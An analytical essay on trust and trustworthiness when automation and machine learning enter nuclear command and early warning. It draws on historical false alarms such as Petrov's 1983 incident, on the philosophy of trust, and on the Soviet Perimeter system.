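# Trust and trustworthiness in automated nuclear decisions

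## What trust means, and where automation enters nuclear decisions

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of systems through which a state's leaders receive warning of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their nuclear forces. In the United States, it includes satellites, radars, command aircraft, radio links and the people who run them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Computers have been part of NC3 for decades. Machine learning, meaning software that works out its own rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, is newer there, and some military programmes now aim to use it close to the point where a warning of attack begins.

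Whether people trust such a system is separate from whether it deserves trust. A crew can doubt every alert from a warning computer that has performed well for years, and so waste good information. A crew can also put great faith in software that nobody has tested under conditions close to those of a real attack, which could help to start a nuclear war by accident.

A decision procedure is the whole chain of sensors, software, rules and people by which a state reaches a decision. A decision aid is software that classifies, assesses or recommends but does not itself decide.

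### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and warranted trust

A system or institution is trustworthy if it does what people rely on it to do in the conditions that matter. Trust is the attitude of a person who accepts a risk because they expect the system or institution to perform. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts it. Trust is warranted if it rests on evidence of trustworthiness and would change if that evidence changed.

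A smoke alarm in a block of flats illustrates the differences between trustworthiness, trust, reliance and warranted trust. The alarm is trustworthy if it sounds when a fire breaks out and mostly stays quiet when someone burns toast. This would be true even if the building were empty. A tenant on the second floor trusts the alarm, and sleeps soundly because it is there. Her neighbour thinks it is no good but leaves whenever it sounds because the house rules require it, so he relies on it without trusting it. The caretaker's trust is warranted because he tests the alarm with real smoke every few months and would replace it if it failed.

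The second-floor tenant's trust is not well founded, even if the alarm is excellent. She relies on a small green light that shows only that the alarm has power, so she would trust the alarm just as much if its sensor were dead but the light still worked.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion is rejecting that output more than its reliability justifies. Someone who wants trust to match the evidence has to guard against both errors, and will sometimes have to argue that people should trust a system less than they already do.

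### From launch to order

Launch on warning, which means retaliating after detecting an attack but before its warheads arrive, strains trust more than any other nuclear decision. The idea goes back to the 1960s. The National Security Archive (2019) has published excerpts from a 1968 Strategic Air Command history that favoured firing on warning as the military answer to Soviet submarine missiles, which might otherwise destroy American missiles in their silos. Its collection also covers the Carter and Reagan years, when the option entered US war plans. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* still describes the silo missiles, the bombers in their normal peacetime posture and the command system as acutely vulnerable to attack.

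The sequence below is the American one, for land-based missiles fired from Russia. They take about 30 minutes to arrive.

1. An infrared satellite picks up the missile's hot exhaust about one minute after launch. This figure comes from a minute-by-minute timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), which also puts the boost phase, while the engines burn, at four to seven minutes.

2. Ground radars detect the missile itself once it climbs above their horizon. This second look satisfies dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensor types working on different physical principles must confirm a warning. The step has no fixed minute, since it depends on the launch point and on where the radar stands.

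3. Crews in the warning centres assess what they are seeing and report it upwards. Three commands share the work, going by the written answers of the nominee to lead US Strategic Command in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* (2025). The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) has the warning mission for the continent, Space Command manages the sensors worldwide, and Strategic Command has responsibility for missile threat assessment.

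4. The President joins an emergency conference. Also on the line are the defence secretary, the country's highest-ranking officer (the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) and other senior officers. According to the Congressional Research Service, they describe and assess the possible attack and explain the options. The President may also consult allies.

5. The President decides. Analysts estimate that there would be less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces reports. Nobody else has a vote, and once the order has gone out there is no calling it back.

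6. The order goes to the launch crews, who check that it is genuine and carry it out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, puts the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines.

These times do not come from an official schedule. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* gives the clearest official figure, a launch sequence of less than five minutes, but that is for the Minuteman II, which the Air Force retired long ago. The RAND research organisation calculated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. The Congressional Research Service is an official body, but it attributes the 10-minute figure to analysts and does not vouch for it. The remaining figures are estimates by independent groups, most of which want the posture changed.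 That is no reason to think the estimates are wrong, and the physics of missile flight leaves little room for exaggeration, but the division of minutes between steps is approximate.

If an incoming missile is in flight for 30 minutes, subtracting RAND's seven minutes for getting the missiles away and the President's 10 leaves about 13 for the satellite, the radar, the crews and getting everyone on the line. That makes about 23 minutes for everything up to and including the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, using a different method, reaches a similar total of 18 to 28 minutes for command and decision together. Missiles launched from a submarine close to the coast leave less time. The Arms Control Association gives them 15 minutes of flight, and subtracting the same seven leaves eight for every step up to and including the decision, so the President would have far fewer than 10.

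The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no rule requires a president to launch when sensors show incoming missiles. It also notes that the Biden administration said in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack, because enough US forces would survive a first strike. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, points out that a president can always wait and gather more information, and that the time available might run to hours or days, though waiting could in some circumstances leave the country worse off. Critics of launching under attack reply that simply having the option creates the pressure to use it.

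The dispute matters for trust because how reliable a warning needs to be depends on what leaders plan to do with it. A state that plans to launch within minutes needs a warning system that is almost never wrong, while one that can ride out an attack can tolerate occasional errors. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, concludes that nobody can judge the risk of AI in nuclear command without considering the forces under that command. Giving up silo-based missiles, for instance, would lower the danger from false warnings whatever software the warning centres ran. US policy is not moving in that direction. Correll told the Senate committee that keeping the land-based missiles at their current alert level was critical.

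### What machines do along the chain

The table shows where the American chain already uses automation, where developers or analysts see a use for machine learning, and what people still do. Planning comes first because staffs prepare the options long before any alarm.

| Step | Long automated | Machine learning in development or under discussion | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Routine computing | Flight paths, attack options | Choosing and approving plans |
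| Satellite detection | Detecting and tracking heat sources | Sorting false missile tracks from real ones | Checking the tracks that remain |
| Radar confirmation | Detecting and tracking objects | Combining radar with other data | Interpreting the result |
| Crew assessment | Processing and displaying data | Alerts with confidence scores | Judging whether an attack is under way |
| Conference | Communications links | Suggesting courses of action | Briefing and advice |
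| Decision | Nothing | No serious proposal | The head of state |
| Order | Transmission | Nothing publicly known | Authentication and launch |

Automation in missile warning is still expanding. In September 2025 a US missile warning squadron formally accepted new data-processing software for its infrared satellites, which Space Operations Command said improved speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing warning systems as semi-automated because they detect and track possible launches, while operators still work out what the tracks mean.

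Sorting false missile tracks from real ones is the best documented use of machine learning in or near nuclear warning. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, a Space Force press article, reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and that there are about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Together, these figures imply only about five real events a month, which seems low for a year with a missile war in Ukraine, so the two figures may count different things. The false alarms are tracks on a crew's screen, far short of a warning that reaches the President. The new software compares dozens of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, and labels it real or false as the data come in.

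In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the developers found that they could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real events. That would still leave about 240 false tracks for each real one. The result also comes from the organisation that was building the software, and Sodders gives no count of the real tracks in the sample. If the mix resembled ordinary operations, the sample contained only about 80 real tracks, too few to show that the software would miss, say, fewer than one launch in a thousand. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the contractor Northrop Grumman had written the algorithms and that operational use would start in 2025. It is not clear from the public record whether it did.

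A filter of this kind counts as a decision aid because it neither declares an attack nor recommends a response. But it determines which tracks the crew sees, and the crew cannot correct an error in a track that never appears on screen.

Combining data from many sensors is more ambitious. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI tools that would do this for space and missile threats. The request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, covers live video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports. Results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software should attach a confidence score to each alert, show its reasoning and record where the data came from. It should also be able to run with an analyst in the loop, with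 a human supervising, or in "automated workflows". Its two outputs are a display for operators and a direct link to automated command-and-control systems.

This is a request for bids, due on 24 September 2026, and it shows only what the Pentagon would like to have. It does not mention nuclear command. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the project to conventional missile defence, where overworked crews must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. Agahi, by contrast, discusses it as part of modernising nuclear early warning. She makes that connection herself, but it is plausible, because a picture of missile threats good enough to guide interceptors would also interest the people watching for a nuclear attack.

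Agreement among many inputs is weak evidence when one fault can produce them all. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working US warning computer, which then displayed an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real. A realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report in a real attack, so only information from outside the data could have shown that it was false. Software that checked the origin of each feed might have caught the error, and the Pentagon's demand for records of data provenance is a step toward such checks.

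Planning is the third area, and there is less public evidence about it. The same article lists plausible uses such as finding the best route for a cruise missile, offering commanders courses of action, and predicting when a part will fail. It does not claim that any state has adopted them, and it concludes that no specific use of AI by any specific country in nuclear command and control is publicly known. It also finds no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision, and several nuclear states have publicly promised to leave that decision to humans.

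Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He sees no evidence that any nuclear state even intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with the Space Force's work on false tracks, which applies machine learning to missile-warning satellites, though he may not count filtering tracks as direct integration. He also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, telling senators in March 2025 that his command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority over it. By June 2026, The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* was presenting AI's arrival in this field as near. These accounts differ mostly over where nuclear command begins, which outsiders cannot settle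 because so much of the detail is secret.

Wherever that line runs, Shanahan expects AI to spread through the intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapons systems that feed the nuclear chain without formally belonging to it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of ordinary military networks connect to them or could. An assessment from one of those networks might reach a president with no indication that software had shaped it.

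### Whose trust is at issue

Five parties have to decide how far to trust such a procedure, and they see very different parts of it.

The operator sees the most, because a warning crew watches thousands of tracks a month and learns which kinds turn out to be nothing. Its trust can therefore rest on long experience, but all of that experience comes from peacetime. No crew has ever seen its equipment report a real nuclear attack. When the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge a satellite alarm in 1983, he had no earlier attack to compare it with.

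The commander or head of state sees much less: briefings, perhaps some exercises, and in an emergency whatever the people on the conference line say. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical chain that is fully automated from the sensors to a high-confidence recommendation for the leader. A human would still make the decision, as official promises require, but could base it only on the machine's conclusion. Shanahan fears a worse situation, in which the leader does not even know that AI played a part.

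A nuclear state's own public has to rely on press releases, contract notices, legislative hearings and the accidents that come to light. From these, an American citizen can learn that developers reported an 80% cut in false tracks, but can't learn the system's error rate in service or find an independent check of the developers' claim.

Allies have a somewhat better view. The United States discusses nuclear matters with them in standing forums, and Correll mentions NATO, a consultative group with South Korea, dialogues with Japan and Australia, and staff talks with Britain. An ally may also depend on American equipment for its own survival. The Independent reports that warning of a missile aimed at Britain would come from US satellites or from the radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire. It puts the flight time at perhaps six minutes from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad and 10 or more from Russia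 proper. A British prime minister would rely on the American warning system even if no one in London had examined its software.

Even an adversary needs some trust that the other side will not mistake an exercise or a computer fault for an attack and fire. It has very little evidence to go on, because the satellite photographs of missile silos and submarine yards that arms control treaties have depended on for decades cannot show code. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that even an inspector in front of a computer could not tell what it was doing without seeing the program running on it, and a state could easily disguise that program's purpose. A rival therefore has to guess, and Shanahan warns that if one state believes another is handing more of its nuclear decisions to AI, that belief could be destabilising even if it is false.

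## Why a trustworthy system may still not be trusted

A rival state that cannot inspect the other side's warning software may fear it even if the software is excellent. This counts against the natural assumption that if a system is trustworthy in some respect, the people concerned will trust it in that respect. If that were true, engineers would only have to build a good enough system to gain their trust.

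The claim includes the words "in some respect" because people trust systems, and each other, with particular tasks. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, point out that a patient may trust a physician to prescribe medicine but not to repair a car. Similarly, a radar can be excellent at detecting aircraft but useless for identifying whose they are. Someone who accepts its detections but won't rely on it to tell friend from foe does not disprove the claim.

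The claim that a trustworthy system will be trusted covers every such system, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. A weaker claim, that better systems tend to gain more trust in the long run, is far more plausible and could be true despite many exceptions. But a crew responding to an alarm cannot wait for that trust to develop.

The claim that a trustworthy system will be trusted is appealing partly because "trustworthy" has two meanings. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, notes that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute of a system and for somebody's perception of it. The claim is worth testing only if the word means the attribute, because if it means the perception, the claim is close to a tautology that people trust what they think they can trust.

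Durán and Pozzi are not quite consistent about how trust relates to trustworthiness. They accept that people can withhold trust from someone who deserves it and give it to someone who doesn't, yet they write that "the presence of one entails the other". Perhaps they mean that trusting someone involves believing that person is trustworthy. That is right, but the belief can be mistaken.

### The links the claim leaves out

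A system's trustworthiness can lead a person to trust it only through evidence, and that link can fail in several places.

People may not trust a trustworthy system because there is too little evidence that it works. A warning system may be excellent on its first day of service, but it has no record yet. Messmer (2025) notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that there is little data from nuclear crises, so software that learned from other crises could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. The same shortage makes it hard to show that a good system would read them correctly.

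Evidence that a system is trustworthy has to reach the person deciding whether to trust it. Secrecy can hide a good record from citizens and allies, but missing information can also lead people to trust someone or something that hasn't earned it. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know she was unqualified.

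Evidence is of no use to someone who can't judge it. A commander may receive many test results for a neural network, which is software that learns patterns from examples, without knowing whether the tests were hard. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on a website about Russian nuclear forces, points out that people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions and so can't be certain they are correct. Prejudice can also prevent trust. Durán and Pozzi draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who has written about people whose word others discount because of their race, gender or class.

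The evidence must also bear on what the person cares about. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a survey by Schneider and MacDonald, which found that the troops who direct air strikes from the ground tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot aboard to drones. They felt that a pilot in the cockpit had more "skin in the game". Other military personnel dispute the finding. If it holds, figures on a drone's accuracy would miss part of what these troops wanted, which was a pilot who shared their danger. A head of state might likewise give little weight to a peacetime accuracy figure if she worries that an enemy could deceive the sensors. Her worry would be reasonable, since Horowitz and colleagues describe false data that can cause a neural network to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

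Good evidence may fail to persuade even a competent judge. In some experiments, people preferred a human forecaster after watching an algorithm do better.

### Four combinations

Since trust and trustworthiness can each be present or absent, there are four combinations. Each has a case from the history of military warning.

| | People trusted it | People did not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | US warning satellites, November 1979: leaders accepted data showing no launches | Opana radar, Hawaii, December 1941: an officer dismissed a correct warning |
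| Not trustworthy | US warning computer, November 1979: missile crews believed a training tape | Soviet warning satellites, September 1983: the duty officer doubted a false alarm |

The 1979 alarm involved two systems, a display and the satellite sensors. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews under the Great Plains strapping themselves into their chairs because they believed hundreds of megatons would land within minutes. Their leaders checked the raw satellite data, as standard procedure required, and saw no launches. People were wrong to trust the display, but the same decision procedure also included sensors they were right to trust.

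One day's result is a rough basis for judging a system, because the result may be due to luck and the system may later change. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked on radar like an American Trident missile, possibly one meant to blind the radars before a larger attack. Forden and colleagues infer that Moscow's satellites helped to calm the situation by showing that no missiles had left the American silos. These satellites belonged to the Oko network, which had raised the false alarm of 1983 and had since been improved. By 2000 most of them had failed or reached the end of their lives, and the network could watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. Its performance in 1995 was by then a poor reason for a Russian officer to trust it.

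### The alarm of September 1983

On the night of 25 to 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and engineer, commanded the bunker south of Moscow that checked alarms from the Oko satellites. The Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its command system only that year. Forden and colleagues explain that it wanted them because they could give Soviet leaders about 30 minutes to decide what to do, compared with perhaps 15 from ground radars.

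The false alarm came at a dangerous time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe, and Soviet leaders worried that an upcoming NATO exercise might be cover for an invasion.

Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a large red screen flashed the word "launch". Petrov later said that the system gave the alert its highest level of confidence. According to the newspaper Sun Journal, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards his post on a mezzanine above the control room. He shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get back to work. He recalled that his legs felt like cotton. The computer then reported four more launches.

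Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because it showed only five missiles. He expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage big enough to cripple the Soviet Union. He also doubted the satellites, which were new, and Physics Today notes that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. In later interviews he added that the alarm had passed through some 30 layers of checks suspiciously fast.

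The absence of missiles on radar was weaker evidence against an attack than it seems, because missiles in a real attack would have stayed below the radars' horizon for roughly the first 15 minutes.

Horowitz and colleagues report that Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and told his superiors the system had malfunctioned. Forden and colleagues say only that he took no action. They think the alarm may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since his account suggests that its officers were calling him for more information.

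The likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues, who call this explanation a guess, worked out that the satellite on duty was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, viewing the missile fields of Montana along the edge of the Earth. The designers had chosen this angle partly to prevent false alarms. A rising missile would show up against black space, and the long path through the atmosphere would absorb much of the sunlight reflected by clouds. Near the equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The computer counted a new launch as each cloud caught the light, so all five reported launches came from the same fault. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that a program meant to filter out such reflections failed.

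The next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different kind of orbit as a backup, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections. Petrov's superiors praised him, then reprimanded him and moved him to another post. RFE/RL says the reprimand concerned paperwork, while Messmer says it was for breaking protocol. Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat. The website Russia Matters quotes him telling an interviewer in 2004 that an official reward was out of the question, because then "someone would have had to take the rap".

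Messmer may overstate Petrov's role in crediting him with saving the world from accidental nuclear escalation. At least three more levels of command stood between his bunker and any decision to launch, and some specialists on Soviet forces hold that Moscow would have waited for actual explosions on its territory. Forden and colleagues consider the launch arrangements at the time unclear.

### A false alarm doubted and a true one dismissed

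Petrov was right to doubt the satellites, which had a serious fault. People sometimes tell his story as evidence that trustworthy systems can go untrusted, but it neither supports nor contradicts that claim, which is only about trustworthy systems.

A better candidate is the US Army radar at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu, Hawaii. On the morning of 7 December 1941 two privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, left the set running after their shift ended at seven, because the truck to take them to breakfast was late. Within minutes it showed an enormous echo more than 130 miles to the north. Lockard first thought the set had broken. He checked it and found nothing wrong, and the two men telephoned the information centre.

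Most of the centre's staff had left at seven, and Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on only his second shift there, took the call. The radar had detected the first wave of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, but nobody told Tyler how large the echo was. He knew that a flight of American B-17 bombers was due from California, assumed that the radar had found them, and told the men not to worry. The bombs began to fall shortly before eight.

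The radar worked and the warning was correct, but this is not quite a clear case of a trustworthy system being distrusted. Tyler trusted the radar to detect aircraft, the one thing it did well. He was wrong about whose aircraft they were, which the radar could not show. Lockard came closer to distrusting a sound instrument, though only until he had checked it. The decision procedure as a whole plainly failed, because the most important evidence, the size of the formation, was not passed on in the telephone call.

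Tyler and Petrov both judged the signal by what they already thought likely. Tyler knew friendly bombers were due, and Petrov believed nobody would start a war with five missiles. Petrov's belief fitted the facts that night, but it would have misled him in the United States in 1979, when the training tape simulated exactly the massive strike he expected from a real enemy.

### If the Soviet system had had a better name

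Petrov doubted the satellites partly because they were new. If they had been in service for ten years and everyone in the bunker had thought highly of them, the argument goes, he might have believed them when the same alignment of sun and clouds produced the same five false launches. The fault would be the same and only the system's reputation would differ. This suggests that trust follows reputation, and reflects a system's quality only as well as its reputation does.

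Horowitz and colleagues write that people are slow to trust information from a machine, but that once they do, they become more willing to give up their own judgment, even when there are signs that the machine is wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting incorrect signals, although the final decision to fire was theirs. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units.

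Still, the argument is weaker than it seems. Petrov's main reason was the number of missiles, and a better reputation would not have changed that. A good ten-year record is also evidence of reliability, not just a source of reputation. Ten years contain 20 equinoxes, so a fault that depended on the position of the sun would have had many chances to appear and damage the system's reputation. The argument works best when the high regard is based on something other than performance, such as the designers' prestige. Even if the argument succeeds, its example is a faulty system that people trust, which is the wrong kind of case to refute the claim.

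Suppose the satellites that gave Petrov a false warning in 1983 had been just as new but sound, and had detected five real missiles. If he had known only what he knew then, he would still have seen a small number of missiles reported by unproven equipment, with nothing on radar for the first quarter of an hour. He would have doubted a correct warning from a trustworthy system, and he would have been as reasonable as he was in 1983. This thought experiment assumes only that a sound system can be new and that an attack can be small. Both are possible, so a reasonable person can distrust a trustworthy system.

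### Does trustworthiness oblige people to trust?

Someone who argues that trustworthy systems will be trusted can instead argue that they should be. People do sometimes distrust trustworthy systems, but this view holds that they are making a mistake and should stop. This position is much better because examples of crews distrusting such systems cannot refute it.

The view that a system's trustworthiness creates a duty to trust it runs into trouble when people reasonably lack evidence that the system is trustworthy. Suppose two officers are each on their first night with a new warning system, and one system is sound while the other has a fault like Oko's. The officers have had the same training and manuals, and neither can tell which system she has. On this view, only the officer with the sound system has a duty to trust it, but neither can find out whether she is that officer. The officer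 with the sound system could be sure of doing her duty only by trusting any new system she was given. The same habit would lead her colleague to believe in an attack that wasn't happening.

The defender might reply that "ought" sometimes ignores what a person knows. In that sense, Tyler ought to have raised the alarm at Pearl Harbor, because things would have gone better if he had. That's true, but it relies on hindsight, so it could not have guided anyone at the time, and it would be unfair to blame someone for failing to act on it.

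Officers still have more modest duties. An officer is at fault if she doesn't read the test results, or if she dismisses them because she dislikes the engineer who wrote them. But her fault is in how she treats evidence, and it would be just as bad if the system turned out to be useless. An army can also order its crews to act on an alarm. The crews then have a duty to rely on the system, but they can fulfil it while doubting everything the system reports.

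### What philosophers mean by trust

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to trust only the trustworthy, rather than simply to trust more. More trust in general would have made Petrov more likely to believe a false warning. She also argues that institutions should be trustworthy and give people usable evidence of it. She is sceptical of disclosure for its own sake, since a large volume of documents may leave readers no better able to judge.

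One objection to O'Neill's advice to place trust well is that evidence in nuclear matters is often secret, which leaves citizens and rival states with nothing to go on. Her view is compatible with this, because withholding trust may be the right response when people have no usable evidence. A state that chooses secrecy has to accept that response.

For the political scientist Russell Hardin, trust is a judgment about someone's motives. I trust you if I think you have reason to take my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. Trust is therefore more like a belief than a choice, and nobody can believe something on command, which is another problem for the supposed duty to trust. Hardin's account fits the aftermath of 1983 rather well. If Petrov was right that the satellites' faults embarrassed influential people, those people had an interest in defending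 the system, and an officer had reason to discount their assurances. The account is less convincing when people do the right thing from conscience, with no relationship to protect. Hardin could answer that conscience is a motive too, but that would make his theory less distinctive.

Annette Baier argued in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* that to trust someone is to let them have power over something you care about and to count on their goodwill not to harm it. This explains why broken trust feels like betrayal. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his habits. If he had slept in, he would have disappointed them without betraying them, because they had relied on his habits and not on his concern for them. Critics have replied that counting on someone's goodwill isn't enough for trust, because a confidence trickster counts on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. It also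 seems unnecessary, since a missile crew may trust an engineer it has never met simply because she is competent and takes her duties seriously.

Several of the writers whom Durán and Pozzi discuss conclude that no one can trust a satellite, because trust requires goodwill. A car that won't start has not betrayed its owner, and in their view people can only rely on software, so it is a plain mistake to speak of trusting it. Joanna Bryson adds a practical worry that companies will escape blame by pointing to the autonomy of their products.

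Others want to keep the word "trust" for AI. Margit Sutrop says that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions behind it. Durán and Pozzi object that designers can't always foresee how a system will behave if it keeps learning. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define a simple form of trust as relying on a system without continuing to monitor it, which doesn't require the machine to have goodwill. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this differs much from ordinary reliance. The definition also suits nuclear warning badly, because a warning crew that stopped monitoring its equipment would not be doing its job.

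Much of this dispute is about what "trust" means. If it means accepting a risk because one expects a system to perform, people can trust machines without goodwill on either side. Those who prefer the word "rely" still face a gap between reliability and reliance, since a crew can refuse to rely on a reliable machine. Bryson's worry that people will blame the machine for what they did themselves is the part with practical consequences. According to Forden and colleagues, investigators did the reverse after the 1983 incident and tried to blame human error for an equipment fault.

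### Insight or track record

Whatever one calls the attitude, it needs some ground. Durán and Pozzi compare two candidates.

The more popular one is transparency, in the sense of showing how an algorithm produces its output. One method varies the inputs and measures how much each affects the result. In one example, software classed a man with high capital gains as having a low income. The analysis traced this mostly to his marital status, relationship and education, rather than to his country of origin, which one might have suspected. Someone reading that analysis learns something real about the software.

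Durán and Pozzi object that the tool used to explain an algorithm may itself be biased or wrong, so it needs checking with another tool, and that one with another, until somebody decides to trust one without checking it. They add that knowing how a result was produced doesn't establish that it is right. A doctor may learn that software classified a mole as cancerous because it is asymmetrical and more than six millimetres across, and still not know whether the diagnosis is correct.

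The alternative is computational reliabilism, which examines the process around an algorithm without requiring access to its inner workings. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives good results more often than not. Evidence that a process is reliable can come from technical testing, the scientific knowledge that went into the system, and open argument among experts about its results. For example, when the AI company BenevolentAI proposed an arthritis drug as a treatment for Covid-19, outside doctors warned of infections in certain patients, and the team became more cautious about recommending the drug for them.

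Nobody can be certain that an opaque system is right, but certainty is rarely available for any instrument, and on this approach a good process can justify belief without it. Readable rules don't guarantee that a system is right either. The Soviet computer of 1983 almost certainly followed fixed rules. Messmer says that rule-based software is consistent in a way that neural networks are not, but consistency would only have made the computer repeat the same mistake whenever the light fell the same way.

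Being right "more often than not" is far too low a standard for nuclear warning. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge the difficulty by imagining a medical system that is usually right but tells one cancer patient that he is healthy, and they ask whether doctors may keep relying on it. They also concede that when only a few kinds of evidence are available, those few will count for too much. Both problems are worse for a warning system, because a single error could start a war and secrecy prevents most open debate. Durán helped to develop computational reliabilism, and the survey treats it somewhat more favorably than transparency.

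American leaders rejected the alarm in 1979 without studying the computer's program or its past performance, because they could compare its display with raw satellite data that the training tape had not affected. Such a check can justify rejecting an alarm even when people don't understand the software and its record is short. It requires a second source that is sound and doesn't share the first one's faults, which is why the Soviet backup satellite watched the American missile fields from a different angle.

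## Deciding what the machine may do and what a person must do

People trust a system with particular tasks, so a machine's job has to be settled before anyone can judge how much trust it deserves. A nuclear decision involves seven functions: detecting, classifying, assessing intent, recommending, authorising, transmitting and launching. Errors tend to do more harm and be harder to undo later in the sequence, which is a reason to automate the early functions first. But each function takes its input from the ones before it, so a minor mistake in detection becomes a very harmful one if everybody downstream accepts it.

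### From detection to launch

Detection means noticing that something hot or fast has appeared. The machine can miss a launch, which reduces warning time, or report one that didn't happen, which distracts the crew. Another sensor can correct either mistake. Nobody could watch half the planet by eye, so the case for automating detection is very strong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds that AI could process more satellite, radar and intelligence data, giving leaders more time. Developers can also check the results, because missile tests and space launches are frequent and someone knows afterwards what each one was.

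Classification sorts real missiles from false tracks. Discarding a real missile is worse than keeping a false track, because the crew never sees what the software discards. Designers could make this mistake reversible by having the software dim doubtful tracks instead of removing them, but that would save less labour. Saving labour is the main reason to automate, since there are about 1,200 false alarms for each real event.

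Assessing intent means judging whether a confirmed missile is an attack, a test or an accident. A mistake here misleads everyone above the warning centre about whether a war has begun. Only information from outside the sensors is likely to correct the mistake, and that information has to arrive within minutes. Software could help by comparing an alarm with more background than a crew can keep in mind, such as exercises under way and flights that are due. But *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, by the security scholar Herbert Lin, classes judgments of intent as inherently risky for AI because there is no clear fact to score them against.

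A leader can refuse a bad recommendation, but in practice that depends on having time to examine it. Lin contrasts choosing targets in advance, when staff can study the software's suggestions at length, with choosing them during a crisis, when they can't. Shortage of time is the best argument for automated recommendations, but it also prevents anyone from checking them.

Authorising a nuclear strike differs in kind from other tasks because a wrong decision either starts a nuclear war, which cannot be undone, or leaves an attack unanswered. Two arguments for automating it are that a machine could guarantee retaliation if the leaders were dead and that it could make a threat easier to believe.

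Computers already transmit orders faster and more accurately than people reading codes aloud. The sender can repeat a lost message while the communication links survive. A forged message is more dangerous, and the crew's check that the order is genuine may be the last chance to stop it. The chain of command has to deliver every proper order and block every improper one, but software that makes orders easier to deliver can also make improper ones harder to block.

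A missile cannot be recalled after launch. Lin notes that an independent way to disable one fired by mistake would reduce the danger, though he does not suggest letting AI fire missiles. Where crews are available, there is little reason to automate the launch unless a government doubts that they would obey. Other people may find the possibility of refusal reassuring.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

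The best-known attempt to automate part of authorisation is the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which dates from the Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, give a short account of how it worked:

1. Someone activated the system.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they registered one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
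4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too, and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

The machine determined who held the authority to launch, but at least two steps still required a person: someone had to switch the system on, and the official in the bunker had to give the final order.

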